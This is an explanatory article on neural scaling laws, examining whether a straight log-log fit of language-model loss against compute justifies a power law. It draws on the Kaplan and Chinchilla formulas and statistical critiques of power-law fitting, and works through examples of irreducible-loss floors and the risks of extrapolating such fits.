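# Does a straight log-log fit show that AI capabilities follow a power law in compute?

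## Power laws, log-log plots and scaling laws in AI training

Neural scaling laws are equations that relate the size of an AI training run to the performance of the resulting model. Researchers usually find one by training a series of models of increasing size and plotting the results with both axes logarithmic. The points often lie close to a straight line, and a power law is a straight line on such a plot, so researchers tend to report that performance follows a power law. Many then extend the line to models that nobody has trained.

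When training results fall on a straight line in a log-log plot, a power law fits at least the runs on the graph. Laboratories and forecasters care about whether the same law will hold for runs a hundred or a thousand times larger, which is a separate question. It is easy to treat the fit as a forecast, because on the graph that only requires drawing the line a little longer.

### Why power laws look straight on logarithmic axes

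A power-law relation between two quantities x and y has the form

y = A x^(−α)

where A is a positive constant and α is the exponent. Multiply x by any factor k and y changes by the factor k^(−α), whatever the value of x at the start. Going from 1 to 10 has the same proportional effect as going from a million to ten million. Exponential decay works differently: there, *adding* a fixed amount to x multiplies y by a fixed factor.

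Taking logarithms of both sides turns the product into a sum and brings the exponent down:

log y = log A + log(x^(−α))

log y = log A − α log x

If we write Y for log y and X for log x, this becomes Y = log A − αX, a straight line that slopes downward with steepness α. Plotting x and y on logarithmic axes produces the same line, because a logarithmic axis gives equal ratios equal space, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. The slope of a power law on these axes therefore gives its exponent.

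Take α = 0.05, a realistic value for language models, and A = 3:

| x | y | log₁₀ x | log₁₀ y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.477 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 1 | 0.427 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2 | 0.377 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 3 | 0.327 |

Each tenfold increase in x multiplies y by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which cuts y by about 11% and always changes the last column by 0.05. The absolute reductions in y shrink from 0.33 to 0.29 to 0.26. Halving y requires multiplying x by 2^20, roughly a million.

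The term "power law" also applies to probability distributions. A power-law distribution describes how often different sizes occur, such as how many cities have a given population. Scaling laws instead relate two quantities, but much of the statistical advice about log-log plots comes from work on distributions.

### Loss, compute and the scaling ladder

In most scaling laws, y is the loss. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p over a large sample of text, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), about 14%. The loss is measured in nats and is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki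 (2026), treats perplexity and cross-entropy as equivalent measures. The loss depends on the text and on how the developer cuts it into tokens, so comparing a loss of 0.9 on one company's code with a loss of 2.4 on web pages is little help in judging which model is better.

Three quantities commonly serve as x: the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the number of training tokens D, and the compute C, which is the number of arithmetic operations in training, in FLOPs. A short count ties them together. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token while the model makes its prediction, which comes to 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4N. If the model sees each of its D tokens once, then

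C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this approximation, and later work has mostly kept it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) checked it against an operation-by-operation count for six models, and the two agreed to within about 10%.

A scaling ladder is a set of training runs of increasing size, made to fit a scaling law. The runs should share a recipe (architecture, data, optimizer and settings) and differ only in scale, but some settings have to change with size. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) therefore defines the loss at a given N and D as the lowest that a search over learning rate, batch size and similar settings can reach, though it notes that any real search covers a finite grid. A badly tuned run has too high a loss,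 which can make a straight line on the plot look curved or a curve look straight.

Every plot of loss against compute also depends on how the compute is used, since the same budget can train a large model briefly or a small one for a long time. Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, and trained models of many sizes at each. At every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because very small models lacked capacity and very large ones saw too little text. They fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took its lowest point. The lowest attainable loss at each level of compute makes up the compute-optimal frontier. A point on a typical loss-compute plot therefore represents the best of a group of runs, and a straight line through such points describes how the best loss changes with compute.

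### The Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained transformers (the network design behind most large language models) with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They reported a pure power law for each of the three quantities, valid when the other two do not hold the model back:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

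L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

These formulas have the same form as y = A x^(−α), with the constant written inside the bracket. The large constants have no fundamental meaning, since they change with the vocabulary. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each worth 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs, and the compute formula gives a loss of about 2.66 nats at one petaflop/s-day and about 2.37 at ten.

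The fits held across eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size. Some of the tidiness came from decisions about what to plot, so the finished line does not show raw measurements. The C in the formula is an estimate of the compute each run would have needed at a very small batch size. Fitting the compute the runs actually used gave a slope of 0.057. Kaplan and colleagues left one-layer networks out of the compute fit because the change from one layer to two made a visible lump in the curve. They also counted parameters without the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers) and remarked that this made the laws much cleaner. They explained each decision, and none is improper.

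They also acknowledged that the trends had to level off eventually, because text is never perfectly predictable, and that without a theory behind the laws it was hard to know when to trust them.

The formulas were used to decide how to split a compute budget between model size and data. In the Kaplan fit, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27, so most of any new compute should go into a bigger model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, connects this advice with the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

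Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, revisited the question with over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Their best-known formula carries the name of the model they built with it, Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The constant E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which a perfect predictor of the text would still incur. The term in N is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the term in D the penalty for finite training. The numbers deserve less trust than their decimals suggest: *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, questioned both the estimates and the narrow confidence intervals around them.

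The frontier follows from the formula with a little calculus. Replace D by C/(6N) and look for the N that makes L smallest. At the minimum the two penalties satisfy

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

and solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Put these back into the formula and both penalties shrink at the same rate, which leaves

L(C) = E + K C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β) ≈ 0.15

Barkeshli and colleagues give the same expression as the standard description of compute-optimal loss. The exponent 0.15 applies only to the part of the loss above E, so it is not comparable to Kaplan's 0.050, which applies to the whole loss. Because of the floor E, this curve is straight on log-log axes only if one first subtracts E. People now say "the loss follows a power law" about both the pure form and the form with a floor, but only the pure form plots as a straight line without that subtraction.

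The Chinchilla paper recommended increasing model size and training data together. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent relating the best model size to compute as 0.50 from the lower edge of the training curves, 0.49 from the lowest points of the loss curves at fixed compute budgets, and 0.46 from a fitted formula for loss. Kaplan's earlier estimate was 0.73. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduce this gap by changing whether they count embedding parameters.

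DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did perform better on language modelling and on nearly every other test. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

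The budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, so this was a real extrapolation, and it succeeded. It confirmed the advice about allocation. It is much weaker evidence for the exact shape of the curve, since many formulas would have favoured a smaller model with more text. Hoffmann and colleagues also acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and no tests at intermediate scales.

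Power laws have remained the default since then. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) reviewed more than 50 studies in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* and found that power laws were the most common form but did not hold for every architecture and training strategy.

### What depends on the fit

Laboratories use smaller runs to settle a frontier model's size, data and much of its budget, because nobody trains such a model several times to find the right size. The researcher Sam Bowman, quoted in Willison (2023), called this sort of prediction "a powerful tool for driving investment", since it lets teams propose projects costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence of success. The predicted best size depends heavily on the exponent. Over a millionfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 multiplies the best model size by about 24,000, and an exponent of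 0.50 multiplies it by 1,000. Each exponent came from a power law that appeared to fit its own runs well. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on about 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times the number used for GPT-3.

Forecasters also use loss curves. Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation set and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures for 13 models that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. They plot loss against release date rather than compute. Training recipes also changed between models, so the points do not form a scaling ladder, and even a perfectly straight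 line through them would not be a scaling law in the sense of Kaplan or Chinchilla.

The vertical axis needs as much care. A benchmark score is the share of test questions that a model gets right, so it must lie between 0% and 100%. Capability, meaning what a model can do, has no natural unit, and researchers approximate it with indices that pool many benchmarks. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether steady gains in loss would become gains on tasks that people care about. In modern models, those gains also depend on reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that follows the pretraining that the loss describes. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, still regards loss as an excellent research tool but points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it does not reflect this second stage. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal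 pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, finds something similar among reasoning models with public weights. With the loss of the underlying base model held constant, their scores on a capability index still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models.

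## Why a straight line is necessary but not sufficient

Statisticians were warning against inferring power laws from straight log-log plots well before the first scaling laws for large language models. The practice goes back to Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the 1890s. Researchers plot how often each size occurs on logarithmic axes, draw a line through the points, and report a power-law distribution with the line's steepness as its exponent. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tested this method on artificial data with a known answer, proposed a replacement, and applied it to 24 real data sets. In Section 4, they call rough straightness a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for a power law, a phrase people now repeat about log-log plots of every kind.

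A straight line on a log-log plot is necessary because a true power law always produces one, apart from noise, so a clearly curved plot is evidence against a power law. It is not sufficient because other distributions also look nearly straight, at least over the range that a modest amount of data covers.

### Three samples that look alike

The demonstration uses 100 random values from each of three distributions, all with a lower limit of 15. The first is a power law with exponent 2.5. The second is a log-normal, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, here with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 2. The third is an exponential with rate 0.125, in which the probability of exceeding a value falls by the same factor with each equal increase in that value. For each sample, Clauset and colleagues plotted the share of values at least as large as x against x on log-log axes. All three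 plots look roughly straight, so a quick look would suggest three power laws with different exponents.

A short calculation helps to explain the resemblance. A plot of 100 values reaches roughly as far as the level that one value in a hundred exceeds. For the exponential that level is about 52, so the whole plot covers a factor of three or four, and most smooth curves look fairly straight over so short a stretch. The log-normal reaches about 600, but it bends very slowly. The logarithm of its density is

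ln p(x) = constant − ln x − (ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)

which is a parabola in ln x. Its local slope is −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ², and with σ = 2 this changes by only 0.58 for every factor of ten in x. The few largest values in a sample scatter widely enough to hide a bend of that size.

With about 100 values or fewer, even the formal test that Clauset and colleagues recommend did not, on average, reject a power law for any of the three distributions. It began to reject the two that were not power laws only as the samples grew, while still accepting the one that was.

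### Estimate, test the fit, compare with rivals

Their replacement for the ruler has three steps. The first is to estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that would have made the observed sample most probable. For continuous data the answer is a short formula:

α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min)

The sum runs over the n values at or above x_min, the point where the power law is supposed to begin. The standard error of α̂ is about (α̂ − 1)/√n, or 0.15 for 100 values and an exponent of 2.5. Most power-law claims concern only the upper tail of a distribution, so x_min has to be estimated too. The method is to try different values of x_min and keep the one with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted law.

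The next step is to test whether the fit is good enough to believe. A computer generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each, and measures each set's distance from its own fit. The p-value is the fraction of artificial sets that lie further from their fit than the real data do from theirs. About 2,500 sets are needed for a p-value reliable to two decimal places. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law when p is 0.1 or less. A high p is the good result here, but it means only that the data have not ruled out the power law.

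The last step compares the power law with specific alternatives, such as the log-normal. It takes the ratio of the probabilities that the two fitted distributions give to the data and estimates how much that ratio could vary by chance. If chance could account for the difference between the two probabilities, the comparison is inconclusive.

To see what the older method costs, they generated 10,000 values from a power law with a true exponent of 2.5, once as whole numbers and once as continuous values, and estimated the exponent in several ways:

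| Method | Whole numbers | Continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| Line through a histogram, equal bins | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 1.39 ± 0.05 |
| Line through a histogram, widening bins | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 1.19 ± 0.02 |
| Line through the cumulative curve, equal bins | 2.37 ± 0.02 | 2.480 ± 0.004 |
| Line through the cumulative curve, no bins | 2.570 ± 0.006 | 2.4869 ± 0.0003 |
| Maximum likelihood, formula suited to the data | 2.49 ± 0.02 | 2.50 ± 0.02 |

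The data here did follow a power law, yet a least-squares line through the histogram missed the exponent by 1 or more. The stated errors were far too small to reflect this. One estimate was 1.39 ± 0.05, which is 22 standard errors from the true value. Maximum likelihood can also be far off if the wrong formula is used. When Clauset and colleagues applied the formula for continuous values to the whole numbers, they got an exponent of 4.46.

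### What happened to the real data sets

The 24 data sets included earthquakes, city populations, surnames, book sales and the words in *Moby Dick*, and somebody had already proposed a power law for each. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test. The seven that failed were earthquakes, forest fires, personal wealth, web hits, web links, the sizes of web downloads, and the metabolic network of a bacterium.

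Some data sets passed the test even though another distribution fitted them better. Solar flares had a p-value of 1.00, the highest possible, yet a power law with an exponential cut-off (a factor that makes very large values much rarer) fitted them significantly better. Telephone calls passed with 0.63, but both the cut-off form and the log-normal fitted them better than the pure power law. After these comparisons, Clauset and colleagues rated the support for a power law as good in one case and moderate in ten, where it fitted well but so did at least one alternative. In ten more it needed the cut-off, and in three it had no support.

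Only the word counts from *Moby Dick* gave good support for a power law, and even there a log-normal fit almost equally well in a direct comparison. The data ruled out the log-normal only for web downloads.

### Why a high R² says little

Many papers support a log-log line by quoting R², the share of the variation in the vertical coordinate that the line accounts for. When a curve falls steadily across a plot, most of that variation comes from the fall itself, and a line that follows the general downward trend will account for most of it. An R² of 0.95 or 0.99 is therefore weaker support than it sounds.

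If X and Y are the two logarithms, the curve Y = −X² between X = 0 and X = 1 is far from a power law, since its slope changes from 0 to −2. Yet the best straight line through evenly spaced, noise-free points on it has an R² of 15/16, or about 0.94.

Shalizi (2010), in *So, You Think You Have a Power Law, Do You?*, showed the same thing by simulating 500 samples at each of a range of sample sizes. The R² of a line fitted to log-normal data settles above 0.9 as the samples grow. Mishler (2016), in *Stat 720 Notes*, adds that log-normal data can give an R² arbitrarily close to 1. A low R² would be informative, but it is rare whatever the true form, so Clauset and colleagues regard R² as a test with very little power to detect a false power law.

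### From distributions to scaling laws

The points above concern distributions, but a scaling law is a relation between two variables, such as compute and loss. To plot a distribution of earthquake sizes, a researcher takes sizes that nobody chose and counts how many fall in each range to get the vertical coordinate. With a scaling ladder, the experimenter sets the compute, trains the model and measures the loss. Neuroscientists also have to distinguish relations from distributions. *Bayesian interpolation for power laws in neural data analysis* (2022) notes that they use power laws as both, sometimes with data that span only one or two factors of ten.

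Many of the statistical methods don't apply to a ladder. The maximum-likelihood formula above needs a random sample of sizes. Applied to a ladder's compute budgets, it returns an exponent that describes the laboratory's choice of budgets and is unrelated to loss. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares cumulative distributions, which a ladder doesn't have.

The general objection to least squares doesn't apply here either, because it depends on properties of count data. The logarithm of a count does not have normally distributed noise, neighbouring points on a cumulative curve are strongly correlated, and a fitted line need not describe probabilities that add up to one. Clauset and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary regression formulas are correct when the noise is independent and normally distributed at each value of x. If the noise also has the same spread everywhere, least squares is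 equivalent to maximum likelihood. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) fits least-squares lines to log L against log N under that assumption about the noise, so it does not make the error in the table above. The assumption can still fail, because poor tuning can only raise a run's loss, and the noise across a series of runs may well be lopsided as a result.

The rest of the warning does carry over, and the best evidence comes from one of the people who issued it. Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, looked at a claimed power-law relation between the population of American cities and their economic output. He fitted it by least squares, noting in a footnote that the analogous procedure is unreliable for distributions. For 366 metropolitan areas he got an exponent of 1.12 and an R² of 0.96. He then fitted logarithmic growth, a logistic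 curve (on which output per person eventually levels off) and a flexible smooth curve with no assumed formula. After he converted their predictions back to city totals, all three also had an R² of 0.96.

Shalizi then simulated cities from the logistic curve and fitted a power law to them. The fit typically gave an exponent of 1.12 and an R² of 0.96, the same as for the real cities, even though the simulated data did not follow a power law. Much of the high R² came from using total output, since a city with ten times the people has roughly ten times the output anyway. For output per person, the power law's R² fell to 0.24.

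The same paper gives a smaller example, the speed at which people walk in 15 cities, towns and villages. The researchers who measured the speeds plotted them against the logarithm of population and drew a straight line, which represents a logarithmic law. Later researchers plotted the logarithm of speed instead and also drew a straight line, which represents a power law. Speeds ranged only from 0.7 to 1.8 metres per second, and over that range the two laws give almost the same curve.

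Loss varies even less across training runs than output per person does across cities. Output per person varied by a factor of 5.2, while the Kaplan formula, with its exponent of 0.050, has loss falling by a factor of only about 2.5 over eight orders of magnitude of compute. But training runs are less noisy. Individual cities scatter around the fitted line by about 23%, whereas the power-law fits that Barkeshli and colleagues made to their language runs have typical errors of a couple of per cent at most. Shalizi thought that separating the candidate laws for cities would take either much smaller fluctuations or many more data points. Training runs have the smaller fluctuations, so they can rule out some curves that city data cannot. Whether they can rule out the curves that matter depends on how far those curves depart from a power law within the range of the runs.

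Alternatives to the power law therefore also need to be tested across runs of increasing scale. Barkeshli and colleagues are among the few in this literature who cite the warning from Clauset and colleagues and act on it. They compared a power law and an exponential, both of which level off at a floor. The power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller when they varied the amount of data and, with one exception, 5 to 100 times smaller when they varied model size. These results rule out the exponential, at least within the range of the runs. But an exponential is often easy to rule out. Clauset and colleagues could reject it for all but three of their 24 real distributions, whereas they could reject the log-normal, which bends gently, for only one. A scaling law that fits better than an exponential still needs to be compared with a gently bending curve.

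Small samples are also a problem for ladders. A hundred values were too few to identify a distribution, but that count doesn't apply directly to ladders, because a careful measurement at a chosen scale is far more informative than one random draw. Even so, the nine fixed budgets of Hoffmann and colleagues give only nine points on the compute-optimal frontier. Fitting a curve with three adjustable constants uses much of the information in those points, which leaves less to test whether the curve has the right shape.

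A straight fit also depends on which points are included. Clauset and colleagues object to choosing the start of a power-law tail by eye, because the result is subjective and sensitive to noise. In scaling work, the choice is often where the power law ends. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* fits points from the smallest network up to the size where the power law breaks down, which was clear by eye in most cases. The paper also describes a more formal check, which fits a circle to the first few points and tracks its radius as more are added, since nearly straight points lie on a very large circle. With either method, the remaining points are straight partly because the points that departed from the line were removed. This is a reasonable way to measure an exponent within a region, but it provides no evidence that the line continues beyond it. In these experiments,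 the line did not continue. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, it ended because the larger networks overfitted. In another set of experiments, it ended for reasons the paper does not fully explain, though a failure of optimization seems likely.

### Does the exact form matter?

Readers drew nearly opposite conclusions from Clauset and colleagues' tests of 24 data sets. In a 2012 article in *Science*, Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter cited the tests when they wrote that the overwhelming majority of reported power laws had failed statistical testing. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Rah Power Laws*, looked at the ratings and noted that only three data sets had less than moderate support for a power law, and that no other specific model did significantly better on any of those three. He concluded that if this was the best criticism available, it was resounding support for power laws.

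His count of three is right if a "power law with a cut-off" counts as support for a power law. Shalizi (2012), in *Cozy Catastrophes*, replied that it should not. The cut-off multiplies the power law by e^(−x/L), where L is a characteristic size. When x is a tenth of L, this factor lowers the value by about 10%, which is hard to notice on a log-log plot. When x is ten times L, it divides the value by about 22,000. Four of the ten data sets in the cut-off group had also failed the goodness-of-fit test for a pure power law, so counting them as successes is hard to justify.

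Hanson was right that a power law roughly described the observed values in most of the 24 cases. But he was also interested in catastrophes larger than any on record, and their probability depends on the shape of the extreme tail. He accepted that the cut-offs lower the odds of the very worst events.

Shalizi (2007), in *So You Think You Have a Power Law*, ends a list of statistical advice with "Ask yourself whether you really care", since the exact form is often unimportant. It is often enough to know that very large values are fairly common, and a log-normal shows that as well as a power law does. Clauset (2007), in *Power laws and all that jazz*, similarly distinguishes summarizing data from explaining them. A power law is one of several concise ways to summarize the data, but explaining them requires an objective reason to reject the alternatives. He thought many theorists wanted to explain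 their data but used methods that could only summarize them.

Whether a scaling law is accurate enough also depends on its purpose. Suppose a local slope of 0.05 at the upper end of a ladder of training runs fits the data as well as one of 0.04. For a run three times larger, the two slopes give predicted losses about 1% apart, and a team that only wants to plan that run can use either. For a run a thousand times larger, the predictions are about 7% apart. The gap is much larger when forecasters estimate the compute needed to reach a target loss. Cutting the loss by a quarter takes about 300 times as much compute at a slope of 0.05 and about 1,300 times as much at 0.04.

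Extrapolating a fitted distribution can produce far larger errors. Applying the recipe's own estimator to values from the exponential in the demonstration gives an exponent of about 3.6. The resulting power law puts about one value in 430 above 150, ten times the lower limit, while the true share is about one in 21 million. Clauset and colleagues note in a footnote that two forms that nobody can tell apart over the observed range may lead to enormously different conclusions far outside it. Forecasts of AI progress often reach well past the largest run, so the exact form does matter for them.

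### The forecasting argument, premise by premise

People who forecast from a log-log plot of training runs usually argue that because the line has held so far, a model with a thousand times the compute will be able to do some particular task. The full argument has five premises.

1. The observed runs lie close to a straight line on log-log axes.
2. Over the range of those runs, loss and compute stand in a power-law relation.
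3. The relation continues as far as the scale of the forecast.
4. The larger run will use a recipe comparable to that of the ladder.
5. The loss that the law predicts for the larger run brings the capability in question.

The plot directly supports premise 1, although the experimenters choose which runs to include. This section has so far covered the step from premise 1 to premise 2, which is an inference about the curve's shape. More precise runs and comparisons with stronger competing curves can strengthen that inference, but they do much less to support premise 3. A relation can follow a power law perfectly across eight orders of magnitude and break in the ninth, and the image experiments above showed a similar straight stretch followed by a break. Support for premise 3 has to come from elsewhere, such as a held-out test on a much larger run or a theory that explains why the relation should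 persist.

Premise 4 is about what engineers will do, so a curve fitted to past runs is not evidence for or against it. A laboratory that changes its data or architecture between the ladder of small runs and the large run may get a lower loss than the line predicted. The forecast would then be wrong even if the power law was right. Premise 5 connects a model's average error in predicting text to something a person would notice, and it could be false even if all the other premises are true.

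For language models, premises 1 and 2 fit together less neatly than they do for distributions, because the usual modern law includes a floor on the loss. Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that a correct fit to the raw loss should look curved. On their view, a raw plot that stayed perfectly straight over a long enough range would be evidence against the standard law.

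## Irreducible loss and the fits it leaves open

The modern scaling law includes a floor on loss because the same text can continue in more than one way. Suppose that after a certain phrase the next token is one word 80% of the time and a different word 20% of the time. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average loss of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50 nats, and no model can do better. A model that gives each word 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of which about 0.19 is reducible.

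*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule as an exact identity:

loss = H + KL

H is the entropy of the next token given the text before it, and it depends only on the text. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when the two match. In the law L = E + A x^(−α), E corresponds to H and the falling term to KL. The identity guarantees that the loss has a floor, but it doesn't determine the floor's height or whether the loss approaches it along a power law.

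### A power law with a floor bends on log-log axes

Once a power law has a floor, a straight log-log plot is no longer even a necessary condition. Take the curve

L = 1.7 + 1.3 x^(−0.15)

whose floor and exponent are close to those in the Chinchilla formula. It follows the standard modern law exactly and has no noise. The table compares it with the best straight line through its first four points on log-log axes, which is the pure power law L = 2.96 x^(−0.047).

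| x | True L | Straight-line fit | True minus fit | Local slope of the true curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.96 | + | 0.065 |
| 10 | 2.62 | 2.66 | − | 0.053 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 2.38 | − | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 2.16 | 2.13 | + | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 (outside the fit) | 1.86 | 1.54 | + | 0.013 |

The local slope of such a curve is α(L − E)/L, the exponent multiplied by the share of the loss above the floor. That share falls from 43% at x = 1 to 21% at x = 1,000, so the slope halves. None of the slopes in the table equals the true exponent, 0.15.

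Yet the line has an R² of about 0.99 and misses each of the four points by only about 1.3%. The bend shows in the signs of the errors, since the true curve lies above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking the residuals for this kind of pattern, because systematic errors suggest that the formula has left something out. With only four runs, though, noise of 1% or 2% in each loss could easily hide the pattern.

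The fitted line becomes inaccurate when extrapolated. At ten times the largest x in the data, it predicts a loss of 1.91, but the true value is 2.03. Near x = 120,000 it falls below the irreducible loss, and at x = 1,000,000 it predicts a loss of 1.54, which no model could reach.

*A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares the two best-known scaling laws, Kaplan's pure power law and the Chinchilla law, as functions of compute alone. Between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOPs, the two formulas agree to within about 2%. At 10^24 FLOPs, Kaplan's gives a loss of 1.66, which is below Chinchilla's floor of 1.69, while Chinchilla's gives 1.91. The two teams used different text and different tokens, so the close agreement is partly luck. The formulas diverge at larger scales because only Chinchilla's has a floor.

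Leaving out the floor also distorts the exponent. In the worked example, the straight line gives 0.047, less than a third of the true value. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that in practice this omission can easily make an exponent too small by more than a factor of two. When they fitted loss against model size for six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger. They expect the exponent of 0.07 that other researchers reported for language in 2020 to have the same problem. According to *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a researcher's account of his own work, people generally set the floor to zero in early fits without saying so, which biased the exponents.

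### Estimating the floor from the same runs

The plot does straighten with the right floor. Subtracting 1.7 from the first four losses in the table leaves 1.30, 0.92, 0.65 and 0.46, each 0.708 times the one before. Those points lie on a line with slope 0.15.

For real text, nobody knows the right floor. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because there is no true generating process from which to compute it. For a collection of educational web pages, they took the lowest floor among their separate fits, 3.18 nats, as a rough estimate. A joint fit to two-layer networks in the same paper gave 2.80 nats.

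Researchers therefore usually estimate E along with the other constants. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) plots what it calls the reducible loss, the loss minus a fitted constant, for images, video and other kinds of data. It treats that constant as an estimate of the data's entropy only under assumptions about what happens with infinite data and compute. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) also fits a law with a floor, then subtracts the fitted floor from the losses of the same runs used to estimate it.

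A straight line after this subtraction is weaker evidence than a straight line before it, because the fitter has chosen E to make the line straight. To see how much freedom this allows, suppose three researchers have the same four losses. They set E to 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8 respectively, subtract it from the losses, and each fit a line to what remains.

| Assumed floor | Fitted exponent | R² after subtraction | Largest error in L, up to x = 1,000 | x needed for a loss of 1.9 |
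|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.132 | 0.9997 | 0.3% | 108,000 |
| 1.7 (true) | 0.150 | 1 | 0 | 263,000 |
| 1.8 | 0.174 | 0.9994 | 0.4% | 1,740,000 |

All three plots would look straight. A higher floor leaves less loss above it, and that remainder has to shrink faster to pass through the same points, so α goes up and A comes down. These changes nearly cancel within the range of the data but not outside it, where the estimates of the scale needed for a loss of 1.9 differ by a factor of 16. The researcher who assumed a floor of 1.8 would say that no amount of compute is enough to reach a loss of 1.75.

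Subtracting the loss at 10x from the loss at x cancels E, so E does not have to be estimated. For this family of curves, the difference is itself a pure power law with the same exponent. In the example, the successive differences are 0.380, 0.269 and 0.190, and their constant ratio of 0.708 gives α = 0.15. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, first show that fitting several power laws at once to a narrow range of model sizes is badly conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause large errors in the fit. They then use this kind of differencing to find good starting values.

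However, differencing does not supply the missing information about the floor. The differences are much smaller than the losses, so the same measurement error is a much larger fraction of them. If the loss at x = 1,000 were 1% too high, at 2.18 instead of 2.16, the last three points would give an exponent of 0.20 and a floor of 1.90. Slight bad luck or poor tuning in the largest run can therefore move the apparent floor by 0.2 nats.

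The same trade-off appears in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which compares two designs for models that handle both images and text. One processes images through a separate pretrained network, the visual encoder, and the other takes in image patches directly. For loss on material with images, each design has six points on the compute-optimal frontier, spanning a factor of ten in compute. The best-fitting shared floor is 0.403, which gives an exponent of 0.300 with the encoder and 0.378 without it. Fixing the floor at a twentieth of that value lowers the exponent with the encoder to 0.144.

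That is an extreme test, but small changes to the floor matter too. Moving the floor by 10% in either direction raises the total squared error by at most 27%. Over that range, the encoder-free design is predicted to catch up at between 4.8 × 10^21 and 9.0 × 10^21 FLOPs, which is always beyond the largest run in the fit. The encoder-free exponent stayed larger at every floor in the test. So the runs are better evidence of which design improves faster than of the value of either exponent.

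### A fitted floor need not be a real one

Subtracting a constant can also straighten a curve that is not a power law with a floor at all. Consider

L = 1.5 x^(−0.02) + 1.5 x^(−0.2)

which falls towards zero, though very slowly. At x = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 it gives 3.00, 2.38, 1.97 and 1.68. Subtract 1.1 and the remainders are 1.90, 1.28, 0.87 and 0.58, with successive ratios of 0.673, 0.676 and 0.674. On log-log axes that is a straight line for any practical purpose, and it suggests a floor of 1.1. By x = 10^8 the true curve is at 1.08 and still falling. The slow term changed so little over the first three factors of ten that the constant could stand in for most of it.

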